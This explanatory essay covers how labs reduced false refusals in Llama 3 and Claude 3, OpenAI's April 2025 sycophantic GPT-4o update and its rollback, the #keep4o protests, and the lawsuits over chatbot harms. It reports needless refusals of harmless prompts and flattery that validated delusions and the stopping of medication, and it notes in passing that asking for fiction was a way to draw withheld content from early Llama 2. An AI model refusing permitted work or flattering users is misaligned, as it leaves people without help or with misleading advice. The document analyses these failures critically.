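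Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Meta Llama 3* (2024), said that better post-training had "substantially reduced false refusal rates" but gave no figure. The next day, *Llama 3 is not very censored* (2024), from the model's distributor Ollama, claimed that Llama 3 had less than a third of Llama 2's false refusals. It illustrated this with pairs of answers from small, compressed versions of the two models, including a pair about killing time at an airport, but such pairs, like screenshots, can't establish a rate.

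### Complaints and competition

The complaints about Llama 2 and Claude 2.1 came largely from people trying to use the models for work. A developer building on a model can report the exact prompt that failed, and the lab can reuse it as a test. Anthropic used feedback from customers and users to collect harmless queries that Claude 2.1 tended to refuse, then used those queries to guide the training of Claude 3.

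A test made of prompts that Claude 2.1 had refused is biased, because Claude 2.1 was bound to do badly on it. A successor could do better on those prompts and still refuse others that nobody had reported. XSTest is fairer in this respect because its prompts were not chosen from Claude's failures.

The influence of competition is harder to prove. Neither company said that it had lost customers over refusals, but both treated fewer refusals as a selling point. Anthropic's launch text, carried by the trade publication AIwire (2024), gave "Fewer Refusals" its own heading next to a section on the models' ability to read images. Meta had people compare Llama 3's answers with those of Claude Sonnet, Mistral Medium and GPT‑3.5 on 1,800 prompts for everyday uses such as advice, coding and creative writing. A model that needlessly refuses is likely to lose such comparisons.

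Because anyone could download Llama 2, Meta also had to compete with altered copies of its own model. A contributor to *llama we doing this again*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, predicted, without giving usage figures, that the refusals would drive harmless users to less restricted alternatives and that strict safety measures might therefore reduce safety overall. Companies that offer only a hosted assistant do not face this risk in the same way.

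### Whether the corrections were better aimed

The corrections were more targeted than Microsoft's turn limit or Google's pause on pictures of people. Llama 3's training examples addressed the difference between killing a program and killing a neighbour, a distinction Llama 2 had failed to make. Meta could focus on it because developers and researchers had identified a pattern in the refusals.

Counting false refusals was not enough, though. Meta had measured them before it released Llama 2 and found that they increased as it added safety data, but the average rate of 0.05% made the problem look small. XSTest drew attention to the requests on which the model did badly, and its unsafe prompts let Meta see that the model still did not fully answer dangerous questions after Meta dropped the system prompt.

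The improvement may still be smaller than the scores suggest. XSTest's prompts were public, so a company could train on them or on close imitations. Röttger and colleagues warn that the test can reveal a weakness but can't prove a general strength.

There is little evidence that the loosening caused harm, but the published tests were poorly suited to detecting any. Neither of Meta's April announcements includes a comparison of how often Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered harmful requests. Harm could have increased in requests involving fiction. Röttger and colleagues argue that refusing some innocent questions about violence in films and games may be worthwhile, because people can disguise a dangerous request as fiction. Meta's testers had found that asking for a story or poem was "a reliable way" to get early versions of Llama 2 to produce content they otherwise withheld. Anthropic's example of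 the science-fiction novel shows why companies wanted fewer refusals of requests about fiction, but a model that helps novelists more readily may also be easier to trick.

Over-refusal persists in some later models. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that a small model from Meta's later Llama 3.2 series still refused a harmless XSTest prompt. Filters outside the model now cause some of the problem. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* warns developers that biology questions and even the codes that identify saved versions of software can trigger them. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users quoted in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* complained that its filters had flagged the words "hello" and "cancer".

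## User ratings and A/B tests: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Needless refusals annoy people, so a company that listens to its users will usually hear about them. Flattery is harder to detect this way because people often enjoy it. In April 2025 OpenAI trained a version of GPT‑4o partly on user ratings, tested it on a small group of users, who liked it, and released it to everyone. Within days people were mocking the chatbot's compliments online, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

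### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. The company expected a fairly subtle change and made no formal announcement, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

By the weekend users were complaining that ChatGPT praised almost anything. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times). Other users tried to bait the chatbot. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes someone who asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer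 to that than they realised. On Sunday 27 April an X user called the update "OpenAI's Gemini image disaster moment", in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

Some examples were more worrying. Axios' *AI sycophancy* reports that Reddit users compared answers in which ChatGPT seemed to cheer on people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Georgetown Law cites a case in which ChatGPT praised a user for speaking their truth after the user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. These are users' own reports, and some may have come from people testing the chatbot.

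OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the version it had released in late March, and the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find out what had gone wrong. On Tuesday Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

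OpenAI published its first explanation on the same Tuesday, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison called the post "relatively thin". OpenAI published a much fuller explanation on 2 May. The company said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, a more serious fault that OpenAI now treated as a possible risk to mental health.

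### How approval changed the training

Early on, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, Georgetown Law reports. In its second explanation, OpenAI blamed training.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, improvements to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change turned the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT into an additional reward signal. OpenAI still considers such ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say what the primary signal measured.

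Two changes can be harmless separately but harmful together. In an example with invented numbers, someone asks ChatGPT whether to put their savings into the cereal café. A frank answer scores 0.80 on the primary signal and 0.50 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.60 and 0.90. OpenAI's engineers consider adding 30% of the approval score to the total, and a separate change that happens to halve the weight of the primary signal.

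| Training set-up | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 | Frank |
| Primary signal at half weight | 0.40 | 0.30 | Frank |
| Full primary signal plus approval | 0.95 | 0.87 | Frank |
| Half-weight primary signal plus approval | 0.55 | 0.57 | Flattering |

An engineer who tested either change alone would still see the frank answer score higher. With both changes in place, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.02. A small advantage can have a large effect if it recurs across many prompts, because training keeps pushing the model in the same direction. In the table, adding approval alone cuts the frank answer's lead from 0.20 to 0.08, which is a warning that is easy to miss.

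Approval scores tend to favour flattery partly because people give them before they can know whether the advice was good. Someone who asks about a plan to open a café may click thumbs-up a few seconds after reading the answer, and is unlikely to go back and change the rating if the café fails a year later. People are also often rating feedback on their own ideas, which makes it harder for them to be impartial.

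User approval had probably shaped GPT‑4o well before April. Mint, citing unnamed people involved in the training, reports that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on their choices. If this is right, the thumbs ratings strengthened an existing influence. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

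Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes a broad effect more plausible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed directly before the question. With the profile, the models wrongly agreed with users about 7 percentage points more often. The profiles described invented people, so the size of the effect in ChatGPT could be quite different.

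OpenAI's account of the causes is plausible but unproven. The company called it an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". Confirming the causes would require retraining the model with one change left out at a time and comparing the results. According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July 2025 OpenAI had published only high-level summaries and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes.

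### The decision to launch

OpenAI's review before release could have caught the fault, but the offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the model. These results provided little evidence about sycophancy, because OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the review.

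Such tests existed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public collections of test questions that OpenAI could have used. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests, and asks what they would have shown. A poor score would have helped only if someone had the authority to stop the launch because of it.

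The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model felt slightly off, though the company says they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good test results, and it launched the update. A week later, it said this had been "the wrong call".

The New York Times investigation adds detail, much of it from employees who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tested those on users. A version known internally as HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off. The team thought it tried too hard to keep conversations going and gave too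 much praise. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This last claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI also said that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o "for a while", so the Slack channel may have been part of those discussions, and its contents may never have reached the formal review. Or the testers may have complained about "tone" when they meant flattery, which is partly a matter of tone. If the employees are right, the team had identified the problem more precisely than OpenAI's account suggests.

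OpenAI didn't say in its explanation how the update affected patterns of use in the A/B test. If the four employees' claim about daily return is right, flattery improved two of the results at once. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times on the record that OpenAI began tracking in early 2023 how often people used the product, and that this was controversial at the time. The reporters write that the return rate had become an important measure by April 2025. An OpenAI spokeswoman defended it as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. It can be, but people may also return because an assistant flatters them.

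Hands-on testing is meant to catch what the measurements miss, so OpenAI gave up most of its benefit when it let good A/B test results outweigh the testers' doubts. It is still hard to stop a launch because a few colleagues have a bad feeling about it. Testers will have doubts about many models that turn out fine, and these testers apparently could not point to a failed measurement.

### Whether people prefer agreement

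Research suggests that HH's test users were not unusual, which makes the April update more important. However, how strongly people prefer agreement varies a good deal with who is judging and what they are judging.

An early Anthropic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), looked for a preference for agreement in data the company had collected to train models to be helpful. People had compared pairs of answers and picked the one they preferred. The study described each pair by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the choice. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. They were also more likely to choose a truthful answer.

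A larger study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), measured how such answers affect people. It first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

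Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute adapted from such a Reddit post and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did.

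People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Even so, participants rated sycophantic replies roughly 9% to 15% higher for quality across the three experiments. In the live chats and in one of the experiments with imagined disputes, they were also 13% more likely to say that they would return with similar questions. They trusted the assistant's ability and integrity 6% to 9% more.

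These are moderate effects from a single exchange, and the participants all lived in the United States. They reported what they intended to do, but the researchers did not check whether they came back. The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral assistant, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some participants may have disliked being criticised more than they enjoyed being praised. This makes little difference to a company running an A/B test, because the sycophantic version gets better ratings either way.

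Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, give reasons to doubt that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter. They point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. Using three datasets of human choices between answers, they had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. For each dataset, they calculated how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one.

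The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, which the 2023 study had also used. It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from different models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of judgements by people in five countries. In all three, the chosen answer and its rival were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user's view had some merit.

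One result behind the averages is less reassuring for OpenAI. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users expressing a preference, much like people who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT. OpenAI's ratings could still look different, because Arena voters compare two answers and ChatGPT users react to one. But a company that trains on its users' ratings is probably more exposed to this bias than one that uses representative panels.

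### Why ridicule worked faster than ratings

Users' thumbs-up ratings, which built up slowly, helped make the updated GPT-4o sycophantic. Each rating was reasonable on its own, but the damage came from training on a great many of them combined. Public ridicule exposed the problem in about two days.

HH pleased its test users and embarrassed OpenAI a few days later, perhaps partly because the praise and the complaints came from different people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH. A quieter majority may still have liked it. OpenAI has not said how the ratings changed after the release.

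Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant has no way of knowing that ChatGPT says the same about everyone's. Social media also let users compare screenshots, which made the praise seem worthless and rather funny. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) changed her mind in a similar way on her own. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, she admits that it felt good when ChatGPT called her outline "amazing" and "a game-changer", until she wondered whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. If she had given the reply a thumbs-up straight away, the rating would have recorded only her first reaction.

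Public ridicule seems to have forced the rollback, though OpenAI does not say so outright. It says it was watching usage and feedback, and in its first post it thanked everyone who had "spoken up". But the A/B test had just come out in the model's favour, so the same kinds of measurement seem unlikely to have made the company abandon it over a weekend. Altman was publicly responding to the complaints, and Turley recalls thinking that OpenAI had to solve the problem "frickin' quickly".

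An earlier warning had not had this effect. In March, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar". Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it, but the company still released HH the following month. The emails pointed to something more dangerous than bad business advice, but because they were private, OpenAI could investigate at its own pace.

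### The flattery that remained

The rollback removed HH, but the version that OpenAI restored, which employees called GG, also had problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said on X made GPT‑4o "too sycophant-y and annoying". They report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. Mint also says that the restored model remained sycophantic. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", which can also be true, since HH was even more sycophantic.

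The April update therefore does not fit neatly as an example of overcorrection. OpenAI said it wanted to make ChatGPT's personality more intuitive and effective, and did not present the update as a way to make a cold assistant warmer. Over the years its staff had already turned what the Times calls a "prudent robot" into a warm friend, and HH went further in that direction than users would accept. The rollback did not go far enough, because it restored GG, which also flattered users.

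Several experts warned at the time that OpenAI might remove only the obvious flattery. Adler told Goldman that a company can train a model not to be sycophantic and end up teaching it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". This could happen if the people or programs grading the answers penalise gushing praise but don't notice when an answer leaves out an important objection. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, said that a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

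Because people are more likely to believe subtle flattery, it can also do more harm than obvious flattery, such as praise for a soggy cereal café. The Times describes how ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact national security agencies. The newspaper places such cases in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly after the rollback, but does not say which version each person was using.

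Later models seem to flatter less. OpenAI says that GPT‑5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Users still disagree about whether the remaining sycophancy has become harder to spot. For TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and more connected, and it partly agreed. When the journalist said in a new conversation that social media had made people lonelier, the answer began "Broadly, yes". The reply may have shifted to please the user or because the second claim has better evidence behind it, and the test is too small to show which.

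## Users who wanted the old model back: GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

After an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI trained its next model, GPT‑5, to agree less readily. It launched GPT‑5 on 7 August and removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT at the same time. So many people protested that a day later the company promised to let paying users have GPT‑4o back. Six months later, OpenAI removed GPT‑4o again, despite an even louder protest on X.

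### The launch

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called GPT‑5 "less effusively agreeable" than GPT‑4o. The company had collected examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much and trained GPT‑5 not to do so. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied, but said GPT‑5's other improvements kept the conversations good. Users who wanted a different manner could choose from four personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd.

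*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT‑4o had been the default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original ChatGPT model. During the GPT‑5 launch broadcast, OpenAI had GPT‑4o write its own eulogy.

Some of the early disappointment had a technical cause. On 8 August Altman wrote that the system for switching between GPT‑5's faster and slower models had broken for part of the previous day, which made GPT‑5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Complaints from that day are therefore poor evidence about the model's personality.

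### What people missed

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first protest through the public English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. There were 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read them all and labelled them with ten codes for different kinds of dependence and attachment.

Many of the posts were about lost companionship. One user felt that their companion, Rui, was no longer himself without GPT‑4o. Another regretted not saying goodbye to "Hugh", and others said the model had comforted them through anxiety or depression. Someone who ran a creative business had treated GPT‑4o as a partner and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Other users complained that GPT‑5 was less creative or ignored their emotions. Paying customers also resented having no say, and one wrote, "I want to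 be able to pick who I talk to."

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety across GPT models, lists "cold," "robotic" and "soulless" among the words that users applied to GPT‑4o's successors.

Lai found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% of the posts and of practical dependence in about 13%, with 6% showing both. The practical share is probably too high, because Lai's codebook also lists a code for feeling valued and understood under practical dependence. That code was applied to 143 posts, while the code for productivity was applied to only 55, under 4%. More than half of the posts fitted none of the ten codes.

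Lai also tested whether the loss of choice made people angrier. Of the posts that mentioned this loss in some way, 28% also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of the rest. Among 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", the figure was 52%, but that is only 16 posts, and Lai treats the result as suggestive. It fits the idea that people were objecting partly to how OpenAI made the change, and not only to GPT‑5.

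### OpenAI gives way

In his post of 8 August, Altman said that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT‑4o, and that OpenAI would watch usage while deciding how long to offer older models. On 12 August, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*, he announced that GPT‑4o was back in the menu for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also said that GPT‑5 would become warmer, though "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". The words in brackets suggest he did not think the protesters spoke for most users.

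OpenAI did not give GPT‑4o back to people on the free plan. It may have wanted to please its customers or save computing power. Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again* reports that Altman restricted another old model, GPT‑4.5, to the $200-a-month plan because it "costs a lot of GPUs", but he did not say this about GPT‑4o.

OpenAI released a warmer GPT‑5 within days. Gülen (2025) reported in *GPT-5 is now friendlier than before* on 18 August that users would notice small touches such as "Good question", which OpenAI said were "not flattery".

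The update that made GPT‑5 warmer is the best evidence that the model was an overcorrection. OpenAI had set out to remove flattery, and less than two weeks after the launch it was adding warmth. But the evidence that GPT‑5 was cold consisted of complaints, many of them from people who had just lost a model they loved and might have found any successor cold. The update affected more people than the return of GPT‑4o did, because it changed the default model, including for people who had never asked for the old one.

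OpenAI continued in the same direction with the GPT‑5.1 series, which was out by November. When it announced GPT‑4o's retirement, the company wrote that feedback from the model's users had "directly shaped" both GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2 (OpenAI, 2026). By then users could choose a base style such as Friendly and adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. These settings let one person have a chattier assistant without changing everyone else's, but they could not restore Rui for someone who believed that he existed only in GPT‑4o.

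Meanwhile, OpenAI was limiting use of the restored model. According to Wu, Nick Turley confirmed in late September that the router for sensitive conversations could override the user's choice of model. Someone who paid to keep GPT‑4o for comfort could therefore be switched to another model mid-conversation, when they most wanted GPT‑4o.

### The second retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said the improvements users had asked for were now in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day.

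The protest resumed at once. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users begging Altman to keep the model. When he appeared on a live podcast, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman didn't mention the retirement directly, but said relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more". Other users tried to build their own copies using OpenAI's API, which gives developers access to its models.

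OpenAI retired GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on the planned date, except that business and education customers could use it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). GPT‑4o was still available through the API, but on 17 February, according to Wu, OpenAI removed the API version that matched the later GPT‑4o in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024.

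Users now had 15 days' notice, compared with none in August, although some did not consider that "plenty". OpenAI could also now offer a warmer replacement and cite a usage figure. Altman had said from the start that usage would affect how long the old models stayed available.

OpenAI had also become more worried about users' attachment to its models. In late August 2025, it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT‑5's advantages over GPT‑4o. In October, it added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. By November, lawsuits over users' deaths had named GPT‑4o. The retirement announcement mentions neither emotional reliance nor the lawsuits, so it is impossible to say how much they influenced the decision. They would have made restoring GPT‑4o again much harder to defend, even if more people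 had been using it.

### What the protesters asked for

Wu followed the protest through both attempts, collecting 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. GPT‑4o mini sorted them into categories Wu had defined, and found an explicit reason for keeping GPT‑4o or objecting to its removal in 22,879 of them.

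| Reason given | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support in work and daily life, or shared history | 11.4% |

A post could give two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Attachment was the most common reason, as in Lai's smaller sample, but most posts that gave a reason did not mention it. Among posts that made a demand, calls for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility (46%) were slightly more common than calls to keep or restore GPT‑4o (42%).

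These figures are provisional. Wu has checked the coding of reasons on 200 posts, where one human coder agreed moderately to well with the majority label from five language models, but has not yet checked the coding of demands. Both studies also cover only people who used a protest hashtag, and people choose their public arguments with some care. A user who mostly missed a companion might write about consumer rights because it sounds less embarrassing.

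### How loud and how many

Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The protesters could therefore be a large group to upset, even if they are a small share of users.

The percentage also depends on whom OpenAI counted. Only paying users could normally choose GPT‑4o, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the 0.1% is a share of them or of all users. If OpenAI counted everyone, and 5% of the 100 million paid (an invented figure), the same 100,000 people would be 2% of those who had the choice. A daily figure would also miss most people who used GPT‑4o once a week.

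OpenAI's own decisions helped make the 0.1% figure small. The company had made GPT‑5 and its successors the default, kept GPT‑4o from free users and moved some emotional conversations to other models. The figure covers people who still chose GPT‑4o in January under those conditions, so it doesn't measure how many would have chosen it in August, when OpenAI brought it back. The announcement gives no figure for that month.

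Even so, the protest was a poor guide to how many users missed GPT-4o. The posts in Wu's collection had 58 million views, more than 9,000 for each account that wrote them. In Lai's sample, ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and 39% of the replies went to Altman. An executive reading his mentions that week could easily have thought that most of his customers were upset about losing GPT-4o.

Wu's daily counts also suggest that OpenAI was not responding to volume alone. Posting peaked around the retirement in February, at a higher level than in August, though part of the growth may reflect a better-organised movement. If volume alone had mattered, OpenAI would have been more likely to give way the second time.

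### A real loss, or a faulty model brought back

One interpretation is that OpenAI restored GPT-4o because it listened to the people it had hurt. They had lost a companion or a working tool overnight, and OpenAI later acknowledged that some needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to another model. Their loss could be real even if GPT-4o had faults. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users were losing a support system and might grieve as they would for a friend.

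A less favourable interpretation is that a small, intense group of paying customers got back a model with known faults. OpenAI had admitted in April that GPT‑4o flattered people, and the version it restored that month still did. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as complacent and people-pleasing, and the warmth that users missed may have been partly this fault. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern.

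That warning is serious, but not every protest can be dismissed as a symptom, because then no user could ever give OpenAI a good reason to keep a warm model. The person who needed GPT‑4o for a creative business had a complaint that didn't depend on flattery, and so did customers who had paid for a choice of models and lost it without notice.

Both interpretations are partly right, because they fit different people and different periods. Users needed time to adjust, which was a good reason to bring GPT‑4o back in August but a weaker reason to keep it for six months, during which some people may have become more attached to it. OpenAI could have avoided much of the problem by announcing a retirement date before it launched GPT‑5. People who needed to move their work would have had time, and the company would have learned how many others wanted to keep GPT‑4o before deciding what to do about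 them.

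## Lawsuits over chatbot harms: the claims and how they reach the product

While some users campaigned to keep GPT‑4o, others were suing OpenAI over it. Families said the model had encouraged a relative to die or had reinforced a delusion, and their lawyers blamed much the same warmth that the protesters valued. Lawsuits usually take far longer than protests to change a product, but they can cost the company much more and mostly push it towards caution.

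### The cases up to December 2026

In the first of these cases, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company makes Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. That autumn the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. No court had ordered this, and regulators and politicians were also pressing the company, so the lawsuit is only part of the explanation. The restriction ended harmless role-play along with the dangerous kind, which made it about as blunt as Google's pause on pictures of people. According to the website AI Productivity, the company agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' mental health.

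Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first such suit against OpenAI on 26 August 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. He had started using ChatGPT for homework and come to confide in it. His parents allege that it discussed methods of suicide with him, validated his plans and offered to draft a note. Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025).

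On 3 February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate twelve cases, so that one judge would handle suits filed in different counties. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers Raine, the seven November suits and four later ones. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and the plaintiff in one other case opposed it. The order halted all twelve cases until the courts assigned a trial judge, and barred most legal motions in the meantime.

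State governments then began to sue, starting with Florida in June 2026. Eight more followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states shared lawyers and whole passages of text but filed separately, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims.

| Filed | Suit | Court | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
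| October 2024 | Garcia v. Character Technologies | Federal court, Florida | Settled |
| August 2025 | Raine v. OpenAI | San Francisco | Coordinated |
| November 2025 | Seven suits against OpenAI | San Francisco and Los Angeles | Coordinated with Raine |
| June 2026 | Florida v. OpenAI | Florida state court | Pending |
| 14 October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia v. OpenAI | A court in each state | Pending |
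| 27 October 2026 | Parents of Bowen Wan v. OpenAI | San Francisco | Set to join the coordinated cases |

None of the suits against OpenAI appears to have produced a verdict. On 1 December 2026 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families in San Francisco as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. OpenAI has lost some preliminary arguments. In April a federal judge refused to accept a parallel suit in state court as grounds for dismissing a case brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. The ruling, reported in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

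Regulators and legislators have applied similar pressure without suing. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered several companies to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions. Groups of state attorneys general sent AI companies warning letters. California and New York passed laws requiring operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

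### What the plaintiffs have to show

The private suits apply old legal doctrines to conversations with a language model, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out. The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, plead several of these doctrines in their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025.

The first claim is design defect, under California's strict product liability rules, which can make a maker liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines say GPT‑4o fails both tests. They argue that no ordinary consumer would expect a chatbot to become a teenager's confidant and then give him instructions for suicide. They add that a safer design was available, because ChatGPT had previously refused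 to discuss the subject.

A company can also be liable for failing to warn people of a danger it knew or could have known about. The Raines say OpenAI should have told parents that users could become dependent on ChatGPT and that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. This claim could succeed even if the design was acceptable, and OpenAI might be able to meet its duty to warn without changing the model.

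Negligence, by contrast, concerns the company's conduct. The plaintiffs must show, for example, that a reasonable company would have tested GPT‑4o for longer or built in a way to end dangerous conversations. In four of the November suits, the plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. If a court agrees, they can use the violation as evidence of negligence.

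All of these claims require the plaintiffs to prove causation, which is difficult when someone was already ill or in despair.

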